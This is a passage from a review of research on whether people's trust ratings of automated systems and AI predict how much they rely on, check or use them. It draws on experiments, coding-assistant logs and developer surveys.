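An aid that is right half the time on a two-choice question is no better than a coin toss, so people may have dismissed it as useless. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after people have used an unreliable system, and they recommend introducing a system only once it is reliable enough.

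Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether feedback would help. Eighty people did the color task and learned the correct answer after every image, but their trust still did not follow the aid's changing accuracy. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with the 50% aid, even after the first group's aid had become the worse of the two. However, the statistical test appears to count each person's six blocks as six separate people, so the difference between the groups is less certain than it looks.

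Holland and Neyedli argue that people kept relying on the aid, because their accuracy rose and fell with the aid's. But their accuracy would follow the aid's even if they never adjusted their reliance. Someone who gets 70% right alone and adopts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements will be 60% accurate with the 50%-accurate aid and 85% accurate with the perfect one. The same problem affects Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, which also inferred reliance from accuracy. Holland and colleagues' experiment recorded switching directly, so it is better evidence of what people did.

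The gap between ratings and use also appears in other tasks. Love and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability diverged from how they used it. Wiegmann and colleagues questioned whether ratings and behavior measure the same kind of trust.

### How trust falls and recovers after a fault

In Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurization experiment, operators rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial, including the two on which a pump failed. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the operators' trust as growing slowly while the pump worked, and adds that failures generally affect trust much more than successes do.

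Lee and Moray used the ratings to build a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. In a simplified version of such a model, the gap between an operator's current and usual ratings shrinks by the same fraction on each trial. If the usual rating is 8, a fault lowers the current rating to 5, and the gap shrinks by 40% per trial, the next three ratings are 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4.

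Ratings in this model can both lead and lag behavior, because trust changes by degrees while the operator must choose between automatic and manual control. Suppose the operator uses the automation whenever their trust is at least 6. After the fault, their rating is 5, so they switch to manual control for one trial. Their next rating is 6.2, so they return to automatic control, although their trust is still well below its usual level. A comparison of the two records would show trust recovering more slowly than reliance. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study, who soon went back to watching videos after the car swerved, may have behaved similarly.

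When trust declines slowly, ratings change before behavior does. If the operator's trust falls by half a point a week from 8, they will keep using the automation for four weeks and stop in the fifth, when their rating reaches 5.5. During those four weeks, the ratings show a problem that the usage records don't. To use this warning, a company would need to know roughly the rating at which each person stops using the automation, which probably depends on things such as how confident the person is of doing the task without help.

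A second experiment in the dissertation supports the idea that trust and self-confidence together track the use of automation over time. A model that combined them with each operator's own bias explained at least 60% of the variance in use. That is far more than the 2% or 3% from comparisons between people in Patton's review, but it doesn't measure the effect of trust alone. It also includes variance explained by the operators' biases, such as a preference some may have for manual control.

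Even if ratings tracked each person's behavior well over time, they might not correlate with behavior across people. In the 1992 study, the correlations across operators were slightly negative. An operator's ratings may show when their trust has dropped without showing whether they use the automation more than a colleague does.

More recent models treat trust as a hidden state. Li, Lu and Yin, in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a model can infer from a run of accepted and rejected suggestions that a person has probably moved from trusting to wary, which may help predict what the person will do next. But if the model infers trust from behavior, its success can't show that a questionnaire would have predicted the same behavior.

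### Trust and reliance over 20 legal cases

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, looked for effects of trust on reliance and of reliance on trust. Participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract.

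People trusted the accurate AI more and relied on it more. Over the 20 cases, trust in it rose, while reliance merely did not decline. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), which appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the same result. If trust ratings can rise without reliance rising to match, a company shouldn't assume that higher ratings will soon lead to heavier use.

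Kahr and colleagues also found that earlier trust was related to later reliance, and earlier reliance to later trust. A replication gave similar results. This is the most direct evidence here that ratings can both lead and follow behavior, and it fits Lee and See's feedback loop. But the same links could appear if some people were more trusting and more reliant throughout, so the conclusion depends on how well the statistical model separates lasting differences between people from changes within a person.

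Patricia Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, covers this work and longer studies, including one that used a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that trust and reliance are related but develop differently over time. Some early experiences anchored people's behavior, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance changed. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system. An error in the first week may therefore lower both trust and use more than the same error a year later.

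### What feedback changes

Without feedback, either trust or reliance can respond to the quality of an aid's advice while the other does not. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, reliance followed the aid's accuracy but trust did not. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, trust ratings remained somewhat sensitive to the quality of the advice, but reliance was not sensitive to it.

Ratings are more likely to predict the next choice when there is feedback, because people then know how the AI has performed. But feedback also makes the prediction harder to interpret, because the same recent error can affect both the rating and the choice.

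Holland and Neyedli found that feedback alone doesn't make ratings follow the AI's performance. Their task may have made changes in performance hard to notice, because the aid's accuracy changed by only 10 percentage points between blocks, or five more or five fewer errors in 50 nearly identical images. They also asked about trust every ten images, whereas Srinivasan and Thomason asked after every problem.

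The wording of a trust question affects how far in advance the rating can predict behavior. Srinivasan and Thomason asked about the AI's help in general. Others asked how confident people were that the AI was right about one particular question, as in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024). By the compatibility principle, the narrower rating should better predict whether people rely on the AI for that question. But people can give this rating only after they have seen the question, so it can't predict days in advance that someone will stop using the system.

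Researchers could separate the effect of trust from the effect of the last result by giving feedback on a random half of the problems. If a drop in someone's rating still predicted less switching to the AI's answer after several problems without feedback, their memory of a recent error would be a less likely explanation. The test would also be more like ordinary use, where people often never learn whether the AI's answer was right.

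## Trust scores and checking the AI's work

People who aren't told whether an AI's answers were right can check the answers themselves. Kohn and colleagues treat double-checking as a sign of distrust, so people with lower trust scores should check more. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar idea to the philosopher Annette Baier. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch.

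Most studies find a weak link in this direction. Small changes to what people see on the screen can alter how much they check the AI's work without changing their trust scores much.

### Why the cost of a check matters

Checking an AI's work can mean glancing at a dashboard or spending an afternoon redoing a calculation. Suppose two accountants use an AI to draft reports, and they lose an hour for each error they miss. The first thinks the AI gets 5% of reports wrong, so she expects to lose an average of 3 minutes per report if she doesn't check. The second thinks it gets 20% wrong, so he expects to lose 12 minutes.

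If a check always finds the error, a one-minute check is worthwhile for both accountants. A five-minute check is worthwhile only for the second, and a 20-minute check for neither. Their trust therefore predicts their behavior only when a check takes a moderate amount of time.

How often people glance matters more than whether they glance at all. Two drivers watching a video may both look up, one every ten seconds and the other every minute, so trust could still predict how often people check, even when checking takes very little effort.

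When checking takes a lot of effort, people's ability and available time also affect how much they check. An expert might verify a legal citation in two minutes, while a beginner needs half an hour. The expert may therefore check more even if both trust the AI equally.

### Glances at automated systems

Patton's average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring is based on three correlations, two of them from a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues. In that study, drivers who trusted the automation more looked at it slightly less, but trust accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variance in how much they looked at it.

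*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that recorded how often people looked at an automated monitoring task. It separated three kinds of trust, which Lee and See had also distinguished: trust in how well the system performs, in the process it uses, and in the purpose its designers built it for.

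People with more trust in the system's performance looked at it less. Trust in its process or purpose had no clear relationship with how much they looked. This makes sense, because a glance can show whether a system is working but not whether its designers meant well. Three experiments are too few to rule out weak links between looking and the other two kinds of trust.

If the difference is real, a questionnaire that adds all three kinds together will predict monitoring less well than one about performance alone.

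### Hovering over a citation

Ding and colleagues studied an equally easy check in a chatbot. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and some saw five.

Each citation was a number, and hovering over it showed a web address. For some participants, the addresses came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

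The researchers counted each hover over a citation as a check. Hovering shows which page is cited for a claim but not whether the page supports it, and some hovers may have been accidents. Even with this generous definition, people checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one.

People checked an answer less when they trusted it more. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.06 fewer checks, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. Ding and colleagues describe the outcome as a yes-or-no variable, but their results vary too much for a yes-or-no variable, so the outcome is probably a count of individual hovers. The slope and its standard error imply a correlation of about −0.10, so trust accounts for about 1% of the variance in checking.

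That figure is probably a little too weak, because the analysis includes answers without citations, which nobody could check. The analysis probably overstates the statistical significance, because it treats ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people. It also doesn't separate people who are skeptical in general from people who check only the answers they doubt.

People could also have rated an answer lower because of what they saw when they checked it. Any such effect does not seem to have lasted, since ratings of the next three answers did not change detectably after a check, even when the citation was irrelevant.

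Adding citations to answers raised trust, although few people looked at the citations. The average trust rating was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. A company that added citations to its chatbot might therefore see trust and checking rise together. But users of the new version who checked more would tend to trust its answers less.

### Reading the evidence

Checking took more effort in *Show me the evidence*, the January 2026 fact-checking experiment. Its 208 participants assessed eight claims, including one that a scone can provide a third of a person's recommended daily calories. For each claim, they saw whether the AI judged it true or false and how certain the AI was. They could also click two boxes to reveal extracts from the documents behind the verdict.

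About two-thirds of the participants also saw an explanation that quoted these documents. Everyone then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

The AI was wrong about four of the eight claims. For one, it concluded with 73% certainty that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, although according to one of its documents, not all do. Anyone who read that document carefully could have found the mistake. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

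The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers asked about the AI's verdict instead and gave people five minutes per claim. Even then, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

After each decision, participants ticked the kinds of information they had used. They ticked the evidence for 68% of decisions and the AI's explanation for 52%. At the end, they answered ten questions about trust. The trust score had these correlations:

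- 0.425 with using the AI's verdict (18% of the variance)
- 0.26 with reported use of the explanations (7%)
- −0.29 with reported use of the evidence (8%)

At a correlation of −0.29, someone with above-average trust has about a 59% chance of reporting below-average use of the evidence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Reported use is an imperfect measure of whether someone opened a document. A person might open both documents, find them unhelpful, and leave the evidence box unticked, while another might tick it after reading only the passages quoted in the explanation.

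The group averages suggest this matters. Among participants who saw no real explanation, 83% opened every document, and the group reported using the evidence for 68% of decisions. Among those who saw explanations justifying the verdict, only 57% did, yet the group reported using the evidence for 71% of decisions.

The researchers recorded the clicks but did not report how clicking correlated with trust. The correlation might well be small, because most participants opened everything.

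The trust questions came last, so it is also unclear whether trust affected checking or checking affected trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence, so in that case checking lowered trust. Half of the verdicts were wrong, which gave careful readers plenty of opportunities to lose trust.

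Two of the questionnaire's ten questions asked about competence, two about honesty and two about the developers' good intentions. The other four asked about relying on the AI or feeling comfortable acting on its information, which is close to the choice participants had just made eight times. This overlap may have strengthened the trust scores' correlation with using the verdict more than their correlation with using the evidence.

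The choice to "do more research" also partly reflected a wish to check further. But nobody had to do the research, so the experiment can't show how many people would have spent an hour on it.

### Correlations that cannot all be right

*Show me the evidence* reports a positive overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and using the AI's verdict, which conflicts with the negative correlations within its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Differences between group averages can produce such a reversal, but the groups in this experiment were too similar to explain this one.

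Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict 52%, 58% and 54% of the time. The overall correlation has a part from differences within groups and a part from differences between them:

overall r = r within groups × √((1 − A)(1 − B)) + r between groups × √(A × B)

Here *A* is the share of the variance in trust that lies between the groups, and *B* is the same share for using the verdict. The published tests imply that *A* is about 1% and *B* about 2%, so the second part can add at most about 0.01. If the correlations within the groups average −0.29, the overall correlation must also be close to −0.29. For the overall correlation to reach 0.425, at least 18% of the variance in each measure would have to lie between the groups, even if the group averages were perfectly correlated.

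Reversing the signs of the three group correlations would not fix the problem, because correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 in such similar groups could not produce an overall correlation above about 0.36.

A better guess is that the three figures are mislabeled and are actually correlations between trust and reported use of the evidence. That would explain why their average, −0.29, is the same as the overall correlation for evidence use. The overall figure of 0.425 is more likely to be correct than the group figures because it is consistent with the slope and the variance explained that the researchers report alongside it.

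Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, submitted the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* in July 2026. It repeats all four correlations without explaining the conflict. It also appears to contain another error. According to the text, people found the explanations less useful when they used the evidence, but the averages show the opposite, at 5.36 with evidence and 4.73 without. The overall average of 4.93 is consistent with those two numbers only if they have been swapped.

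Both versions also report a test statistic of 0.091 for trust, but the p-value they give, 0.40, would fit a statistic of 0.91. These slips don't change the main findings, but they make a reporting error more plausible than a real reversal.

In the thesis, people used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using the evidence, and in 64% of the others. Reading the evidence may have revealed errors, or people may have turned to it when they already had doubts. Either way, people often accepted the AI's verdict even when they checked it.

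### When checking changes and trust does not

Both experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of the screen, and in both, checking changed much more clearly than trust.

In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of people without a real explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Average trust was one or two points lower without a real explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a real explanation probably felt less need to open the documents because the explanation quoted the relevant parts.

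Ding and colleagues found that 58% of people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical. Some of the difference in checking is mechanical, since a moving mouse is more likely to touch one of five citation numbers than a single one.

Ease of access may matter even more. *Show me the evidence* cites earlier experiments that provided links to outside web pages, which only 10% to 28% of people followed. For some health questions, the figure was about 7%. When the documents were one click away on the same screen, most people opened all of them.

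The experiments differed in other ways too. The fact-checkers had to imagine that their job was to publish assessments, which gave them a reason to read the documents. A fair test would give people the same task and documents, and vary only how hard the documents are to open.

If convenience does have such a large effect, a rise in checking doesn't necessarily mean that a company's users have become suspicious. They may be checking more because the company moved the sources to a more convenient place on the screen.

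### Whether cost changes the correlation

The available correlations do not clearly rise or fall as checking takes more effort. The table includes the 2012 experiment by Pak and colleagues that Patton left out of the average for monitoring.

| Behavior | Study | How researchers recorded it | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the automation | Hergeth and colleagues | eye tracking | −0.25 and −0.27 |
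| Hovering over a citation | Ding and colleagues | mouse movements | about −0.10 |
| Clicking for more information | Pak and colleagues | clicks | 0.35 |
| Using evidence in a decision | *Show me the evidence* | participants' own reports | −0.29 |

The correlation for hovering is not directly comparable with the one for using evidence. The hovering correlation uses single answers, while the evidence correlation uses each person's total over eight decisions. Single answers are noisier than totals, so the same underlying link would look weaker for hovering.

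The positive correlation in Pak and colleagues' experiment may depend more on the kind of information than on the effort of clicking. In the fact-checking experiment, people with higher trust reported using the AI's explanations more and the underlying evidence less. Reading more of what a system provides can be part of using it, while looking at independent evidence is a way to test it. If a log counts both as "engagement" or "checking", their opposite correlations with trust could cancel out.

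People also need some trust in the evidence for a check to be worthwhile, so someone who distrusts both the AI and its sources may see little point in opening those sources. The fact-checking experiment hid where the documents came from, and several participants said this made the evidence hard to trust. Some looked for statistics as a sign of quality.

None of these experiments measured the checks that take the most effort, such as redoing the AI's work or tracking down a source without a link. The accountants' example suggests that trust would predict such checks poorly if almost everyone thinks they take more effort than the risk of an error justifies.

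### When people report their own checking

Researchers can survey people about how much they trust an AI and how often they check its answers. This is easier than tracking their eye movements or clicks, but it is weaker evidence, partly because both measures come from the same questionnaire.

Some people choose high or low numbers for everything on a survey, which usually makes two measures look more closely related than they are. But this habit can hide a negative link, such as one between trust and checking. Suppose the two truly correlate at −0.30, but 20% of the variance in each answer comes from the habit. The observed correlation would be 0.80 × (−0.30) + 0.20, or −0.04, and trust and checking would look almost unrelated.

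The wish to sound consistent has the opposite effect. Someone who has just reported complete trust in an AI may hesitate to add that they check everything it writes. A survey could therefore make the link between trust and checking look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on which effect is larger.

People may also exaggerate how much they check because they think they should, or they may misremember. Participants in the fact-checking experiment reported on each decision immediately, which reduced the memory problem. People answering a survey about the past month have to rely on general impressions of their own behavior, and may remember checking one important answer but forget fifty others that they accepted without checking.

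## Trust and use outside the laboratory

Software already records how often people accept an AI tool's suggestions, so companies don't have to ask them. To test whether trust scores predict this behavior at work, researchers could compare each user's trust rating with that user's log. But many studies of coding assistants use only one of the two, and some treat the log as a measure of trust.

### Accepted code at Google

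For *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, Brown, D’Angelo and colleagues (2024) sampled about a million suggestions that Google's internal coding assistant had shown to 59,000 of the company's developers. Each suggestion was several lines long, and the developer could accept or ignore it.

The researchers used acceptance as a stand-in for trust, arguing that developers who accept code make themselves vulnerable to its mistakes. They had no trust scores to correlate with the log, but their results are still useful because they show how many other things affect acceptance.

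| Circumstance | Change in the odds of acceptance |
|---|---|
| The developer is certified in Google's style rules for the language | +31% |
| The assistant's own estimate that the developer will accept is one standard deviation higher | +23% |
| The suggestion is in the shortest or longest third | −22% |
| The developer is working on a file of tests | −21% |

If a developer would otherwise accept 30% of suggestions, certification would raise the rate to about 36%, and working on a test file would lower it to about 25%. Brown and colleagues suggest that people writing tests may already know what they want to type. In that case, a developer can trust the assistant just as much in a test file and still accept fewer of its suggestions.

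The researchers also interviewed 12 developers about what affects their trust. One reported very low trust in suggestions written in C++, because they couldn't judge whether the code was good. The logs fit this account, since certified developers accepted more suggestions, although Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would imply that experts rely on the assistant less. Experts can check a suggestion quickly, and they may also like the assistant's style, which it learned from code that had passed Google's reviews.

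Other interview answers matched the logs less well. Developers said they trusted AI less for critical work, but a task's official priority did not predict acceptance. They also stressed familiarity with the tool, which had only a small effect. Priority is a rough measure of how critical a task is, and the interviews took place when some of the tools were new, so neither mismatch is strong evidence that developers misjudge their own behavior.

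### When researchers call acceptance trust

*Trust in AI*, from Google's DORA research program on software teams, reports that Google developers who often accepted AI suggestions submitted more code changes. It concludes that developers who trust AI more are more productive, but the logs show only a link between accepting suggestions and submitting changes.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) criticizes using "trust" to mean acceptance of an assistant's suggestions, partly because a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the trust is appropriate. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) instead measures trust with a questionnaire and written answers. It also points out that many programmers get code from a chat window, where acceptance is harder to count. Acceptance is even harder to count with coding agents,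 which can edit many files at once.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure even of reliance, because a developer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, cite a study in which developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes another study in which people accepted 82% of suggestions, but only 52% remained in the finished code. A developer who accepts code to read it more easily, then removes most of it, would look very trusting in an acceptance log.

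*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compares accepted and rejected suggestions in a company's logs to find out how they differ. Studies like this could improve tests of trust scores, because an analyst who already knows which suggestions people usually accept can check whether adding trust scores improves the prediction.

In one study, Google also used its internal satisfaction survey to ask developers how much they trusted the output of AI tools, according to DX's newsletter article *Why developers lose trust in AI tools*. A company with both trust ratings and usage data could calculate the missing correlation if it matched them by person.

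### Ratings and logs from different people

Sergeyuk and colleagues had logs from one group of developers and questionnaire answers from another. The logs covered two years of work by 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant built into their programming software. The questionnaire went to developers who had previously said they used AI tools, and 62 replies were usable. Its questions covered satisfaction with the tools and reliance on them, but not trust.

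In the logs, AI users wrote much more code than non-users and also deleted much more. The people who answered the questionnaire reported higher productivity but little change in how they edited code. Developers may not notice how AI changes their work, the two groups may have worked differently, or "editing" may have meant something different to the respondents than it did in the logs. Testing these explanations, or calculating a correlation, would require logs and questionnaire answers from the same people.

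*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* summarizes a workplace study that followed developers as they began to use an AI tool regularly. The developers came to see such tools as more useful and enjoyable, but their views of the tools' trustworthiness did not change. They also reported higher productivity, although logs showed no significant change in how much code they produced. The logs measured output, so they can't show whether trust predicted reliance. But the study suggests that people can come to value a tool more without trusting it more.

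### How accurately people report their use

When logs are unavailable, researchers often ask people how much they use AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at a selective US college and compared their answers with logs of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and logs from ChatGPT users at another US college. The students' reports of what they used AI for were broadly consistent with both.

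This is reassuring about the overall picture, but the logs did not come from the surveyed students. Most of those students used ChatGPT instead of Claude, and the students in the ChatGPT study had volunteered their logs. Even if the averages matched exactly, individual answers could be inaccurate. If half of the students overstated their weekly use by two hours and the other half understated it by two hours, the average would be right, but the errors would still weaken any correlation between trust and reported use.

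People may also have reasons to misreport how much they use AI. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns that students may underreport their use because they fear looking dishonest or less able. At a company whose managers want everyone to use AI, employees might exaggerate instead. Either could create a false link between trust and use. For example, a student who worries about seeming dependent on AI may play down both.

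Some people may not know whether they use a tool a lot or a little. In *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at work, users often felt they were not using Copilot enough. The study recommends comparing these impressions with each person's usage data, because some may already use it well and others may overestimate how much they use it.

### Intending to rely on a system

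In many surveys, the outcome is what people say they *would* do. Rehman (2026) surveyed 345 university-educated adults who had used automated decision-support systems. Rehman asked them how accurate, timely and easy to use the systems were, how they felt about trusting the systems, and whether they intended to rely on them. Rehman concludes that trust "strongly predicts" the intention to rely and describes a sequence in which judgments of a system lead to trust, which leads to reliance.

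The study didn't measure reliance, so it can't show that trust predicts it. It also measured trust and intention in the same survey, which can inflate the link between them. A single survey can't show which came first, so the order in the model comes from theory. People who already intend to keep using a system might rate it as more trustworthy to justify that choice.

A strong link between trust and intention also says surprisingly little about behavior. Suppose that trust correlates with intention at 0.70, and another study finds that intention correlates with behavior at 0.50. If trust affects behavior only through intention, and nothing else connects the two, the correlation between trust and behavior is:

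0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

Trust would then explain about 12% of the variance in behavior, compared with 49% for intention. Without that assumption, the correlation between trust and behavior could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, given the two known correlations. It could be negative because the people whose behavior matches their intentions may not be the ones who report high trust.

There may be a large gap between what people say about sources and how often they check them. In an annual survey by the programming website Stack Overflow (2026), 93% of developers said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people checked a citation in only about 10% of the answers that had one. The participants and tasks were different, and someone may value a citation without needing to open it every time. Still, the 93% is not a reliable forecast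 of how often people will check.

### Did trust fall as use rose?

Journalists and companies often describe a paradox in which developers use AI more and trust it less, usually citing Stack Overflow's survey. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Meanwhile, trust in the accuracy of AI fell from 40% to 29%, according to its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

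The exact numbers vary between reports. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that trust fell from 43% to 33%. It puts use in 2025 at 84%, but this includes 5% who only planned to start.

Stack Overflow also changed its questions about AI use and trust in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the usage question changed from yes-or-no to how often people used AI. Stack Overflow says that it added a neutral option to the trust question, which drew some answers away from the other options.

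The students' answers suggest how much this could matter. The share with some or high trust fell from 49% to 37%, but the share with high trust rose from 4% to 6%. The whole decline came from people who "somewhat" trusted AI, the group most likely to choose a neutral answer if offered one. Some of the decline may still be real, since opinions of AI tools also became less favorable that year.

The 2026 survey changed the trust question again. Stack Overflow reports a "huge increase" in trust, from 31% to 87%, but the new answers describe when people trust AI instead of how much:

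| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines four of these answers. A developer who tests every line of AI code might have given the neutral answer in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing their opinion. The new question is informative, but it can't show whether trust rose.

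DORA's survey of software professionals shows trust and use rising together. TechTarget (2025) reports that use of AI rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, while the share with little or no trust in it fell from 39.2% to 30%. The same article says that 70% trusted AI at least "somewhat" in 2025, down from 87.9% in 2024. Those two figures can't be comparable, because 87.9% and 39.2% add up to more than 100%. If everyone outside the 39.2% trusted AI at least somewhat, the 2024 figure would be about 61%, so trust rose.

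The usage figures may not be fully comparable either. The 2024 figure covers people who used AI at least once a day, according to Crouse (2024) in *AI and Platform Engineering Are Transforming DevOps, Finds Google’s DORA Report*, while the 2025 figure covers anyone who uses AI at work (Google Cloud, 2025).

The wording of the trust questions could explain part of the difference between the two surveys. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists five levels of trust in the quality of AI-generated code, from "not at all" to "a great deal", with "somewhat" in the middle. If "somewhat" counts as trust, DORA's total is much higher than the total from Stack Overflow's 2025 question, which let people in the middle choose a neutral answer.

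The surveys also reach different people. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users are more likely to take part. Some of these users may resent a technology that has drawn visitors away from the site. Neither survey follows the same people from year to year, so a change in who responds can look like a change in opinion.

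### Why opposite trends say little about prediction

Even if trust did fall as use rose, trust could still predict who uses AI. In an invented example, a company has 100 developers and, between the two years, starts to expect everyone to try its AI assistant.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who trust the assistant | 50 | 40 |
| Users among them | 40 (80%) | 38 (95%) |
| Developers who do not trust it | 50 | 60 |
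| Users among them | 15 (30%) | 42 (70%) |
| All users | 55 | 80 |

From the first year to the second, the share of developers who trust the assistant falls from 50% to 40%, and the share who use it rises from 55% to 80%. In both years, though, developers who trust the assistant are more likely to use it, with a correlation of 0.50 in the first year and 0.31 in the second.

The link between trust and use weakens because many people now use the assistant for reasons other than trust. A survey of users alone would show a steeper fall in trust, from 73% to 48%, because most of the new users are skeptics.

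Pressure from employers is only one possible reason for such a change. A tool can become more useful without becoming more trusted, as the workplace study found. Developers may also have fewer alternatives if colleagues stop answering questions on public forums. People can also use AI more by giving it work in which mistakes are easy to catch. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it mainly to write code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it mainly to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

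An increase in both trust and use, as in DORA's survey, doesn't show that trust predicts use, because both averages can rise even if the most trusting people use AI no more than anyone else.

To find out whether trust predicts use, researchers have to compare people within the same survey. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 62% of all respondents had a favorable view of AI tools, compared with 71% of daily users. The correlation between a favorable view and daily use depends on what share of respondents were daily users. If the share was 70%, about 41% of the other respondents had a favorable view, and the correlation was about 0.28. It would be about 0.23 if the share was 60%, and about 0.37 if it was 80%.

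However, people can view a tool favorably without trusting it, since they can enjoy using a tool they know makes mistakes. Stack Overflow plans to release the survey's full data set, which should let researchers compare each respondent's stated trust with their reported use.

As more people use AI, asking whether they use it becomes less informative. If 90% of developers use it, a yes-or-no question groups someone who asks for help once a week with someone who hands over most of their work. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports a finer measure from DORA, in which 37% said they relied on AI a moderate amount, 20% a lot and 8% a great deal. This measure gives trust more variation to predict, but it is still self-reported.

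### Matching each rating to a log

Studies that match trust ratings with usage logs would capture conditions that experiments usually lack. People at work choose their own tasks, face the consequences of mistakes, and can often stop using a tool that annoys them. Logs also contain many decisions per person, which makes the measure of behavior less noisy. Brown and colleagues' sample averaged 17 suggestions per developer, while a full log could contain thousands.

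At work, trust is hard to separate from almost everything else that affects use, including the quality of the AI's suggestions. A developer who writes common kinds of web page may get excellent suggestions from a coding assistant, while a colleague who maintains an obscure old program gets poor ones. The first developer will probably trust the assistant more and accept more of its suggestions. The company could use that correlation to forecast who will use the assistant, but raising the second developer's trust would not improve the suggestions.

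Analysts can compare people who work in the same language and on similar files, as Brown and colleagues' data would allow, but they can't adjust for things nobody recorded, such as a manager who insists on using AI. Analysts also can't tell from a log whether someone rejected a suggestion out of distrust or because they already had a better idea. Asking for the trust rating before the logged period would at least prevent the logged behavior from influencing the rating.

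The study would also need to be fairly large. If the true correlation is 0.15, close to the average in Patton's review, researchers would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Sergeyuk and colleagues sent 1,231 invitations and received 67 complete replies. At that rate, 350 replies would take about 6,400 invitations, even if everyone who replied shared their logs. The people who refused to share them might well be those who least trust the tool or the company behind it.

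## Whether trust scores can stand in for appropriate reliance

A company could match trust ratings to usage logs to learn whether employees who trust an AI accept more of its suggestions, but this wouldn't show whether they accept the right ones. A hospital, for example, wants its doctors to follow a diagnostic aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A doctor who trusts the aid completely may never overrule it.

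### Measuring both kinds of mistake

People can accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so a measure of appropriate reliance needs two numbers:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance rate = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

Like agreement, these rates include cases in which the AI didn't change the person's answer. Suppose an AI gets 20 yes-or-no questions wrong, and Nadia answers each one before seeing the AI's answer. She gets 8 wrong herself and keeps those answers when the AI agrees. She gets the other 12 right but switches to the AI's answer on 3 of them. Her over-reliance rate is 11 ÷ 20, or 55%, although the AI changed her answer on only 3 questions.

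In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only disagreements. Raees and Papangelis describe the two resulting measures, which one can write as ratios:

relative AI reliance = changes to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

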